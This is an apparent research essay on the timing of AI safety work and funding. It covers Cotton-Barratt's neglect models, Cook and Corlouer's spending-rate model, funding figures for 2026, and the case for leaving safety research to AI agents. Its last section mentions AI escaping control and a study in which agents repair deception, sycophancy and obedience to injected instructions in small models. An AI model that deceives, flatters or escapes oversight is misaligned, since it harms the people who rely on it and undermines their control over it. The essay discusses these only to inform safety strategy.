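Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. For ordinary research, the first model is probably closer to the truth. The second applies only if growth comes from earlier work and does not level off. But effective altruism's growth slowed sharply, and most AI safety organisations opened after AI had improved. The reader who thought that early and late work cancel out made an exception for fields that grow because of their own past work. He thought cultured meat might be one, but doubted that AI safety was.

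Recruitment is different because it aims to bring in more work. Using the first model's median values, an hour of recruiting for the later problem beats an hour of direct work on the soon one if it leads to more than about 3.3 hours of equally relevant work. Ord's figure was a hundred hours, and even a tenth of that would be enough. The first model is therefore a strong argument against early direct work aimed at the distant future, but a much weaker one against capacity building. Cotton-Barratt was unsure how work that attracts more people compares with direct work on soon scenarios.

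### How much weight the guesses can bear

The guesses all came from people at the same institute. The eight guesses about probability followed a discussion, so they were not fully independent. Five people guessed each of the other ratios without discussion. Cotton-Barratt was reluctant to take the output at face value and said that replacing one person's numbers with another's might reverse the conclusion.

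He was more confident that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude better than the other. This is reasonable for the central guesses, although a ratio of 153 is more than two orders of magnitude. Even so, if typical projects of the two kinds differ by only a factor of three, an unusually good project of the less valuable kind can easily beat an ordinary project of the more valuable kind.

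The shape of the returns can also reverse the answer. A common family of curves, called isoelastic, makes the value of an extra unit proportional to 1/x^η. If η is 1, returns are logarithmic, and if η is 0, they do not diminish at all. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that the funder Open Philanthropy used 0.375 for money given through GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. For its own grants, it usually assumed logarithmic returns. Putting different values of η into the first model, with the same median guesses, gives these results:

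| η | How fast returns diminish | Value of soon work ÷ value of later work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | 0.33 |
| 0.375 | As in Open Philanthropy's model of GiveWell | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | Total benefit follows the square root of total work | 1.04 |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | Faster than logarithmic | 10.4 |

The soon scenario comes out ahead only if η is above about 0.48. Charities that distribute mosquito nets have slowly diminishing returns because there are many similar families to help. Some safety work resembles this more closely than research on an unsolved problem does. A team that tests each new AI model for dangerous behaviour does roughly the same job every time, and twice as many testers can check almost twice as many models. The argument from neglected soon scenarios is therefore weaker for this repeated work than for research on unsolved problems.

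### Whether the soon scenarios are still neglected

Cotton-Barratt had a second reason to expect neglect, which did not depend on the models. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, someone who spends 20 years preparing for it has a 99% chance of looking foolish. He acknowledged that people also like close, concrete problems, but thought the fear of looking foolish was probably stronger.

That fear must be weaker now that prominent forecasters think AI may well take over AI research within a few years. According to an essay in the newsletter Multiplier, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance that AI research is fully automated at roughly 25% by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. His estimates are a convenient starting point for updating the first model.

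As an illustration, suppose AI arrives around the end of either 2030 or 2040, and the amount of safety work done each year keeps growing by 20%, close to McAleese's estimate for technical staff. The total work done by 2040 is then 6.2 times the total by 2030. If the two dates are equally likely and relevance still favours soon work by a factor of 1.5, the ratio is 1 × 1.5 × 6.2 = 9.3.

| Chance of the soon date | Chance ratio | Value of soon work ÷ value of later work |
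|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 9.3 |
| 80% | 4 | 37 |

On these assumptions, work for the soon date is more valuable if that date has more than about a 10% chance. If growth slowed to 10% a year from now on, the total by 2040 would be only 3.4 times the total by 2030, and the threshold would rise to about 16%. Someone who trusts the forecasts with a median around 2050 could reasonably put the chance of the soon date above or below that threshold.

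The essay in Multiplier used a similar calculation to decide whether someone should start a master's degree in public policy. It assumed that work is three times as valuable in worlds where the crucial decisions come before 2029 as in worlds where they come between 2029 and 2036, and a third as valuable if they come after 2036. It applied these weights to Greenblatt's rough view of when the important decisions about AI will happen:

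| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

With these weights, two years of study from 2027 no longer look worthwhile, even if the degree would make the student 40% more effective each year afterward. The weights came from a 2024 survey on a slightly different question, and the essay says they may be completely wrong. They give the earliest worlds nine times the weight of the latest ones, which is close to the 9.3 above, but both figures rest on guesses, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

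According to the same essay, the field's actual division of effort is probably not far from these weights, so the field may already have corrected the imbalance. Ord, in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, agreed that work for soon scenarios is more neglected but still wanted a balanced portfolio. But in the first model, a soon scenario can remain neglected even when everyone is working on it. Suppose all safety work until the end of 2030 is for the soon date, and only half of it remains useful if AI comes in 2040. The later problem would still end up with 5.7 times as much useful work, because people would have ten more years to do it.

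The second model gives a very different answer if the field has changed focus. In 2015 the median guess was that three times as much past work had gone to the later problem. If three times as much has now gone to the sooner one, and the two dates are equally likely, the ratio is 1 × ⅓ = 0.33. The models' answers then differ more than they did in 2015. Few people would be working on the later problem, so a new researcher could make a large difference to its growth, provided that she attracted others who would not have joined anyway.

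The value of work also depends on things other than neglect. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compare cases in which AI automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. They estimate that a future without a takeover would be about 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because very fast progress could leave a handful of people in control of nearly everything.

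Cotton-Barratt's models have no such term, because they give the same value to preventing a catastrophe regardless of when it would have happened. Adding one to the illustration would reduce the 9.3 to between 6 and 7, so it matters much less than the guesses about probability and attention. Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in the figure, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the 2027 case ahead.

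Work that assumes AI will come soon could be more valuable than its neglect alone suggests, because people may have more influence over how AI is developed. One contributor to *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, a 2020 discussion, noted that if AI comes soon, people have a good idea which projects will build it, and some people who worry about safety already work on them. If it comes later, a less sympathetic company or a government might be in charge. Forethought makes much the same argument and adds that AI development may move to China. But people who worry about safety may not have influence over the companies they work for.

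The answer also depends on whether someone has skills or money to offer. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, Taylor and MacAskill think it will be hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars, because new organisations take time to start and new researchers take time to train. Experienced people who can begin immediately will be scarcer than money, so Taylor and MacAskill think these people probably have the most leverage if automation comes by 2027, and funders if it comes closer to 2035. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the soon scenario can be short of skilled labour while having more money than it can use, so an experienced researcher's extra hour may be very valuable there even though an extra dollar adds little.

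Some work that prepares for AI arriving soon will also help if it arrives late. Taylor and MacAskill note that such work builds a research community that can move on to other problems. This makes the work a safer choice than it appears in models that treat the two scenarios as separate problems, but the work can also harm the later effort. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if it became too prominent and AI did not arrive on schedule, people might stop listening to warnings about the later danger. He thought it should be possible to guard against this. Doing so is harder when well-known forecasts name particular years.

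## How fast to spend a fund for safety work

A funder who invests this year's money instead of spending it will usually have more to spend later. This gives her a reason to wait that a researcher lacks, since a researcher can't save this year's working hours for a later year. The funder therefore has to decide what share of her fund to spend each year.

### The case for patience

A dollar invested at 5% a year above inflation grows to about $130 in a century. A donor who cares as much about people in 2126 as about people today therefore needs a good reason to spend it now. *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) presents Philip Trammell's case for investing and letting later generations decide how to spend the money. Those generations will have more money and know more, and Trammell thinks this outweighs the risk of financial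 loss or a change in society's values.

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives the standard formula for someone who spreads a budget over an unlimited future:

share of the fund to spend each year = r − (r − δ) ÷ η

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, and δ is the discount rate, which is how much less the spender values a benefit for each year of delay. As in the isoelastic curves above, η measures how fast returns diminish, but here it applies to each year's spending separately. If returns are logarithmic, η is 1 and the fraction of the fund to spend each year is δ. A donor who discounts the future by 0.5% a year should then spend 0.5% of her fund a year, whatever the interest rate.

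Impatient donors can give a patient funder reason to spend even more slowly. If they already pay for this year's work, an extra dollar does less good this year than in a later year when their money has run out. In the simplest version of Trammell's model, patient funders spend nothing at first and impatient ones spend nothing later. A law that forces charitable funds to pay out a minimum each year can then greatly reduce the good a patient funder does. For a patient funder with a tiny share of the total money, Trammell finds that such a law is almost as bad as losing the whole fund.

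### How a near arrival date changes the problem

Patience pays only if the money stays useful. Savings do nothing for safety if a catastrophe happens before anyone spends them. In the formula, a constant yearly chance of losing all use for the money works like a higher discount rate, so a 10% chance adds about 10 percentage points to δ. With an interest rate of 5%, the best spending rates are:

| η | Discount rate of 0.5% | The same, plus a 10% yearly chance that money becomes useless |
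|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always better to wait | 16% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 2.75% | 7.75% |

A funder with logarithmic returns who would otherwise be extremely patient spends a tenth of her fund every year when the yearly risk is one in ten.

The formula still fits AI safety poorly because it assumes that each year's spending does good only in that year, as a household's spending on food does. But safety research accumulates, and its value depends on how much exists when AI arrives. The chance of arrival also changes from year to year.

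### The Cook and Corlouer model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model with both features. In it, a single funder controls all the money meant for AI safety and divides each year's spending between research and influence. Research covers technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe models. Influence is control over how companies develop AI, through personal connections or policy.

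Money, research and influence are stocks that rise and fall over time. With a prime for the yearly rate of change, the equations are:

M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^a × R^u − mR

I′ = c × y^b × I^v − nI

In the first equation, money (M) grows at rate r and falls with spending on research (x) and influence (y). In the second, research (R) grows with spending, but with diminishing returns because the exponent a is below 1. Existing research can make new research cheaper or more expensive, depending on u, and a fraction m of existing research goes out of date each year. Influence (I) works the same way, except that the factor c falls as more groups compete for AI companies' attention.

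Research and influence combine into preparedness (S), which determines the chance of success if AI arrives at that moment (Q):

S = (gR^ρ + (1 − g)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

The weight g sets how much research matters relative to influence, and ρ sets how easily either can replace the other. The second equation is an S-shaped logistic curve. Extra preparedness raises the chance of success only a little at first, most near the midpoint S₀, where the chance is 50%, and only a little again near the top. A larger k makes the middle of the curve steeper.

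The funder wants to make U as large as possible:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−δt) dt

U is a discounted chance of success. The integral runs from the present onward and weights the chance of success at each date t by the probability density p(t) of AI arriving then, and by a discount for other disasters that could make the work useless.

As an example of how the integral works, suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 or 20 years. A slow plan gives a 30% chance of success at the early date and 60% at the late one, while a fast plan gives 40% and 50%. Both plans average 45%. But with a 2% discount rate, U is 0.35 for the fast plan and 0.34 for the slow one, because another disaster is more likely to happen before the late date than before the early one.

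These were the main inputs:

| Input | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Growth of unspent money (r) | 20% a year, falling toward 8.5% |
| Power on research spending (a) | 0.3, so doubling it yields 23% more |
| Power on influence spending (b) | 0.2, so doubling it yields 15% more |
| Effect of existing research on new research (u) | 0 (none) |
| Effect of existing influence on new influence (v) | 0.3 |
| Research that goes out of date (m) | 3% a year |
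| Influence that fades (n) | 25% a year, so half is gone in 2.8 years |
| Influence per dollar compared with 2015 (c) | 0.6 in 2022, falling eventually to 0.02 |
| Weight on research (g) | 0.6 |
| Ease of replacing influence with research (ρ) | 0.3, where 1 is perfect |
| Discount rate (δ) | 2% a year |

Each year's research output grows with that year's spending to the power of 0.3, which is a strong reason to start early. Before interest and depreciation, a fixed sum spread evenly over ten years buys about five times (10^0.7) as much research as the same sum spent in one year. A funder who saves everything for the end therefore wastes most of the money, much as researchers who all start late would waste most of their effort.

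### What spending rates the model favours

Cook and Corlouer varied the median arrival date and the difficulty of the problem, then had a computer search for the best schedule in each case. The table gives the average share of the fund to spend per year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the gain in U over spending a steady 4% a year, split evenly between research and influence.

| Difficulty, with the chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
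|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium (10%) | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard (4%) | 35% (+12%) | 6% or 8% (+6%) | 5%, 6.5% or 9% (+2%) |

The post gives different figures for the hard case in different passages. With any of these figures, spending rates are lowest when the problem is hard and the date is distant.

Every rate was higher than funders' spending rates at the time, which Cook and Corlouer put at 3% a year or less. They estimated about 2.6% for Open Philanthropy and 1.9% for the FTX Future Fund, after guessing what share of each fund's capital was for AI. The best schedule usually gave a 5 to 15% higher chance of success than spending only the investment returns. These gains are relative, so a 10% gain would raise a 30% chance of success to 33%.

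A harder problem calls for faster spending if AI is likely to come soon, but slower spending if it is likely to come later. Raising the chance of success to 50% would take about 5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case. If AI is likely by 2030, a funder with a hard problem has to spend quickly to get anywhere near the level of preparedness at which more work raises the chance of success fastest. If AI is likely to come in 2050, she can let the money grow until she can afford to reach that level.

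The calendar years in the columns are out of date, but the intervals are still usable. A median of 2030 was eight years away in 2022, so that column now suits someone whose median is about 2034. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050 is 24 years away, which falls between the other two columns. The AI Futures Project's dates are closer than any column's interval.

Cook and Corlouer also built a second version, in which the funder's resources include people, skills and trust as well as money. These resources grow by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. Spending them produces direct work that quickly goes out of date. With a median of 2040 or 2050, the funder should spend at most about 3% of them a year, compared with 5 to 10% for a median of 2030. This supports Ord's preference for building capacity when the wait is long, and for the same reason, since spending fast-growing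 resources early gives up their later growth.

### When to bet on late or early arrival

The model only occasionally supports saving money for the less likely case in which AI arrives late, even for someone who thinks AI will probably arrive too soon for anything to be done. This is because of the shape of the success curve.

Suppose there is a 90% chance of early arrival and a 10% chance of late arrival. A funder can buy 20 units of preparedness before the early date, or save and have 70 units by the late one. Take a steepness (k) of 0.1, and assume that early research stays useful:

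| Chance of success with no further work | If she spends for the early date | If she saves for the late date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5.3% |

In the first row, 20 units bring her almost to the middle of the curve, so she should spend now. In the second row, they leave her on the flat part at the bottom, so saving is about seven times as good, even though it helps in only one case in ten.

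Betting on late arrival therefore makes sense only if the chance of success today is very low, savings can reach a steep part of the curve within a few decades, the discount rate is low, and influence either stays affordable or matters little. In Cook and Corlouer's example, the median arrival date is 2030 but the chance of success today is only 0.1%.

Betting on early arrival can make sense even with a median forecast of 2050 if research cannot replace influence and influence is fading or becoming more expensive. If officials and companies will listen to safety researchers now but not in ten years, money saved for 2040 may buy good research that nobody uses. Cook and Corlouer thought this bet deserved more study because the chance to make it will pass.

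They also found that early spending should rise both when research is highly serial (u = −0.5), meaning each advance makes the next more expensive, and when it is highly parallel (u = 0.5), meaning each advance makes the next cheaper. The serial result surprised them, and they left it for later work.

The equations offer a possible explanation if we ignore depreciation and the starting stock, and define total effort as the sum of the yearly values of x^a. In parallel research, the stock grows with the square of total effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the research. This puts the steep part of the success curve within reach, which also explains why a richer fund should spend faster in the model. In serial research, doubling total effort increases the stock by only 59%, so money saved for a distant date adds little, whereas the first part of the research helps whenever AI arrives. The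 same effect makes scenarios where AI arrives soon more valuable under logarithmic returns.

Serial research in this sense gets more expensive but has no minimum length, so the model leaves out the strongest form of serial depth.

### Last-minute spending after a fire alarm

In the main results, nobody knows AI is about to arrive until it does. Cook and Corlouer also modelled a "fire alarm", after which funders know exactly when AI will arrive. In their scenario, a leading company has built a dangerous system and is holding it back, and they guessed that a less careful rival would catch up in about half a year.

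A short alarm, in which funders spend 10% of their money over six months, increased U by 36%. A long one, in which they spend 20% over a year, increased it by 56%. Both gains are larger than most of those from a better spending schedule, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should learn to recognise an alarm and plan for it.

These two figures are among the least reliable in the post. Trammell, who commented on the model, noticed that the value of last-minute spending depends on the unit in which money is entered. Cook and Corlouer wanted research spending to have worse returns during an alarm, so they lowered the exponent on spending from 0.3 to 0.05. If $400 million is entered as 400, this cuts yearly output from 6.0 to 1.3, as they intended. If it is entered as 0.4 billion, the change raises output from 0.76 to 0.96. Cook replied that the model counts in millions, so the effect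 has the right direction, and that the main results include no alarm. But the size of the alarm's benefit still depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

In Cook and Corlouer's test, an alarm increased early spending, perhaps because the extra help at the end brought the steep part of the curve within reach. An alarm could also justify saving, since it gives the savings a use, and Cook has said that good last-minute opportunities would make the main spending rates too high. Whether an alarm raises or lowers early spending probably depends on the inputs.

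Real warnings are also much less clear than the modelled alarm. A funder who saves for an alarm has to act on disputed evidence, such as METR's November report, and may need months to sell assets.

### How far to trust the numbers

The model has about 40 inputs. Cook supplied the estimates, which Corlouer did not necessarily endorse, and wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". Cook and Corlouer published the code so that funders could enter their own guesses, which is a better use of the model than copying its percentages.

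They considered the model's biggest weakness, especially for distant dates, to be its assumption that the funder pays for all safety research. Universities and companies also do safety work, and if they do enough of it, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AI, that safety work does not speed up AI, and that safety work does not become easier as AI improves.

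Trammell thought the approach was reasonable for a funder who controls the whole budget. A funder who controls only part of it, as in his own work, has to consider how others will respond. He also thought the model contained errors large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

Another commenter suspected that much faster spending would do harm, for example by giving the movement a reputation for extravagance. The model can't produce that result because in it there is always another project worth funding, even if it is slightly worse.

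Cook and Corlouer estimated the fund's size at $4 billion or more by adding Dustin Moskovitz's $8.2 billion, Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion and $7.1 billion from other donors, and assuming that about 15% of the total would go to AI safety. The estimate was out of date less than three weeks after the post appeared on 24 October 2022, when Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy.

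Without his fortune, the total would have been less than half as large, and its growth since 2015, which they used to justify the 20% rate, would have been only about 6% a year. Their tests show that slower growth lowers the best spending rate, though it stays above what funders were then spending. Halving the initial fund reduces U from 0.32 to 0.22, a bigger loss than most of the timing mistakes in the model would cause. A fund that depends on one volatile fortune may therefore gain more from spreading its investments than from perfecting its spending schedule.

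In November 2022, Cook added a test that draws nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges. The best fixed spending rate in this test was 4 to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. He used few samples, so these results are also rough, but for a funder who is unsure about everything, they are better guides than the 35%. They support spending somewhat faster than 3%, but much more slowly than the top of the headline range.

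### A model in which leftover money has value

Michael Dickens built a simpler model that led to lower spending rates. In it, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Nobody knows when AI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If enough research has been done when AI arrives, the funder can spend whatever is left on other good things. If not, everyone dies and the money is worthless.

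| Median wait for AI | Best spending rate in Dickens's model |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 30 years | At most 3% a year, around the expected date |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In both models, the best plan spends faster when AI is closer, which was the main thing Dickens wanted to check. But his rate never goes above 5% a year, whereas Cook and Corlouer's reaches 35%. Much of the difference comes from the value Dickens gives to money left at the end. In an earlier draft he gave it none, and the best plan spent far more each decade, in some cases the whole fund at once. His model also assumes that money can be turned into research instantly, at any scale, so a funder loses less by waiting.

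Dickens applied similar equations to labour. With a median AI arrival date of 2050, a 20% return on capacity building and only 1% of the necessary labour available today, the best plan was to only build capacity until 2050. In the half of cases where AI arrives earlier, no direct research would have been done. The plan is again a bet on late arrival, and it depends heavily on the assumption that today's workforce is a hundred times too small.

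### What a better forecast is worth

In a follow-up, Cook asked how much a funder gains by learning that her forecast is wrong. He compared two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who switches from being certain of one to being certain of the other, and changes her spending to match, raises her own estimate of U by 20% or 35%, depending on the direction of the switch. In the version with people and skills, the gains are 18% and 45%.

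A small change of mind, such as moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the early forecast, makes almost no difference, because a funder who takes both dates seriously already has a schedule that works fairly well for either. The potential gain is largest for people who are nearly certain that AI will arrive soon, since they may be giving up a lot of growth unnecessarily. A funder who was already split between 2027 and the 2040s therefore has less reason to change her spending after METR's report than one who had dismissed the early dates.

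### What funders spend now

AI safety funding has grown enormously in the past year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform last updated on 1 November, lists these amounts, many of them estimates:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
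| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | About $17 million | About $53 million |

The rows add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. The true totals are lower because some funders give through others. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and Macroscopic's figure is an upper limit for all its causes. The OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its AI grants. Even so, funding has probably at least doubled in a year.

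The spending rate is harder to calculate because much of the money is in shares that the owners have not yet sold. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If 15% of that is for AI safety, as Cook and Corlouer assumed for an earlier group of donors, this year's $1.85 billion is about 3% of the safety money. If only 5% is for safety, the rate is 10%. Including the fortune behind Coefficient would lower both rates. Funders may therefore be spending several times as much money as last year but still no more than the 3% of the fund that Cook and Corlouer thought too low.

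The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case of slow spending. It plans to give at least $1 billion in a year across all its programmes. That minimum is less than 0.5% of the value of its stake in OpenAI, which was worth roughly $220 billion earlier in 2026.

Some evidence suggests that good projects still go without money. In one open round this year, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the $1 million available paid for only 33. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main round but recommended $63 million. Very large projects are scarcer. In September, Coefficient began looking for founders to start new organisations, each of which can eventually receive more than $200 million. A funder who wants to spend 20% of a large fortune this year may have to help create the organisations that will receive it.

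The new money also carries a risk like the one Cook and Corlouer missed in 2022. TNW points out that if AI shares fall, the budget for independent checks on AI companies will fall with them. Donors can reduce this risk by selling some shares once they can, even if they do not plan to give the money away immediately.

### Whether to save for an intelligence explosion

In July 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson made a new case for waiting to spend in the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. They think investments could grow 10 to 100 times before or during it. Donors could then pay for AI workers instead of spending years hiring and training people.

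Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* recommends that a large donor give away 30 to 50% of their current budget before the end of 2029. It reports that a draft by MacAskill suggests about 5%. Spread evenly from August 2026, these come to 9–15% and about 1.5% of today's budget each year. The result of Cook and Corlouer's random-input test falls between the two rates.

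The most important objection in the reply is that other donors' money will grow too. Someone who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all the funding. If she waits until it has grown to $10 billion, future donors who already own AI shares may be giving $1 trillion a year, and her share will be 1%. If impact is proportional to her share, she does 50 times as much good by giving now.

The factor of 50 is too high because most of that trillion would go to other causes. If only 5% of it, or $50 billion, went to safety, her $10 billion would be about a sixth of total safety funding, and giving now would still be three times as good as waiting. The objection also reverses Trammell's argument that a patient donor should wait if others will run out of money, because in this case others will have far more later.

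How fast to spend also depends on what money can do after AI takes over most research. Mowshowitz, quoted in the discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, thinks that by then people will either have lost or have plenty of funding. A commenter replied that MacAskill cares less about whether humanity survives than about how good the future is if it does, and that donors may see how to improve that future only once the intelligence explosion begins. Cook has since guessed that capital will most likely not be useful after superintelligence, which favours faster giving.

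In Cook and Corlouer's terms, MacAskill expects a long alarm with excellent returns, whereas they assumed that last-minute research money would achieve very little. He acknowledges that his case for waiting could fail if philanthropy can grow only through slow practical experience that extra AI labour cannot speed up, and he thinks the case is much weaker for small donors.

Some opportunities will disappear in any case. *We need unhobbled donors*, written before the November US midterm elections, argues that political positions taken in 2026 will shape the 2028 campaign, so money that arrives later will have much less influence on policy. In the model's terms, spending now is a bet on influence that is becoming more expensive, and it applies even to a donor who expects AI in the 2040s.

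Both sides support some early spending to prepare for later giving. MacAskill thinks the best grants today may be those that let donors give more, and more effectively, when the crucial period comes. Manifund replies that ordinary grants already do much of this, because new organisations need time to find out what works and earn trust, and funders need practice in giving away large sums. A donor who plans to spend most of her fortune in 2030 therefore still has reason to fund new organisations now.

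## Leaving safety research to AI systems

MacAskill suggests that donors save money until they can hire AI workers, and a researcher can make a similar argument for delaying her own work. If AI systems will soon do safety research faster and more cheaply than people, her work this year will be a tiny part of the total, so she might as well do something else until those systems are ready.

Hanson's case for waiting was that later researchers would have more knowledge and money. Automated safety research, which AI systems do largely by themselves, would also give them a much larger workforce.

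### How much to leave

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed the best-known version of this plan in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals people intend. Leike wanted to build an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up this research. It would help people align a more capable system, which would help with the next one. People would only have to recognise good solutions, which he thought was often easier than finding them.

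In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike distinguished designing and running experiments from deciding what to work on, from the broad direction down to the next step after a finished paper. He expected ordinary progress in AI to automate the experimental work and thought safety researchers should concentrate on automating the decisions.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the other, AI that people can safely use helps them make the next systems safe, measure their risks and hold back dangerous ones. The safety loop has to outpace or restrain the development loop. If AI labour speeds up development while safety research still depends on people, Carlsmith expects people to lose control quickly, unless the safety problem is fairly easy or developers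 hold back. He therefore thinks people must work hard to achieve automated safety research, so his argument does not support waiting for it.

Some people reject the plan because they think very little of the research can be left to AI. Carlsmith describes MIRI's leaders as believing that AI will not be both safe and useful for this work until humans have made radical progress on alignment, and that humans may first have to enhance their own intelligence.

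Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask what else can wait in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They answer a sceptic who would prepare only for alignment. If superintelligent AI turns out misaligned, the sceptic says, no other problem will matter, and if it turns out aligned, it can solve the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand helps only until it does. But they give several reasons why other work cannot wait:

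- Some problems come before the help. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the more capable AI that might have stopped it.
- Some choices close early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how many armed drones they build later.
- Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials and company heads usually stay in office for years.
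- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but a winner would have no reason to share.

The risk of AI escaping human control mostly arises before AI systems can help with safety research, because a system capable enough to do that research may already be dangerous.

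### How long the help has to last

Suppose a safety problem needs 300 researcher-years of work, 100 people can work on it, and in two years AI will multiply their output tenfold, to 1,000 researcher-years per year. If the danger arrives half a year after that, they can do 500 researcher-years of work with AI's help, so they would solve the problem even if they did nothing in the first two years. If it arrives only a tenth of a year after, they can do 100 with AI's help, so they succeed only if they did the other 200 in the first two years.

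| Time between AI's help and the danger | Total if people wait | Total if people start now |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 500 | 700 |
| A fifth of a year | 200 | 400 |
| A tenth of a year | 100 | 300 |
| A twentieth of a year | 50 | 250 |

The first two years of work therefore decide the outcome only if the helpful period lasts between about 5 and 16 weeks, since AI can do all the work in a longer period and even an early start is not enough for a shorter one. If the period is equally likely to be any length up to a year, starting now raises the chance of success from 70% to 90%. If AI multiplies output a hundredfold, starting now raises the chance only from 97% to 99%.

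The deferral argument is correct that very productive AI lowers the value of today's research. But it depends on the period in which AI can help being long enough to use that productivity, and on the extra research being as good as earlier research. Research that must be done in sequence would also gain less from extra labour.

### Repairing faults that have a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs), leaking private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Chen was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Kirchner works at Anthropic, and the agents ran on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8.

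For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and sent its code to another AI system for approval. The agent then trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and shared the result with the other agents. The rules barred agents from copying answers from a stronger model or using the test questions.

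The score combined results from three to five standard tests, called benchmarks. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method closed. The score was the geometric mean of these percentages. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 20%, but a method that made no progress on one test would score zero regardless of its results on the others. They also rejected methods that clearly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

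In all ten cases, the highest-scoring method also reduced the fault on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods reduced the faults but did not remove them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of the faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability.

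The agents had an advantage because they could revise their ideas after every score, whereas the researchers submitted theirs without seeing how they performed. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of their lead may be luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the results as a direct comparison.

The costs may matter more than whether the agents or the humans performed better. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. A safety team can therefore run a complete automated search for about the price of one untested human idea. Researchers who mainly contribute by suggesting training methods for well-measured faults should take the deferral argument seriously.

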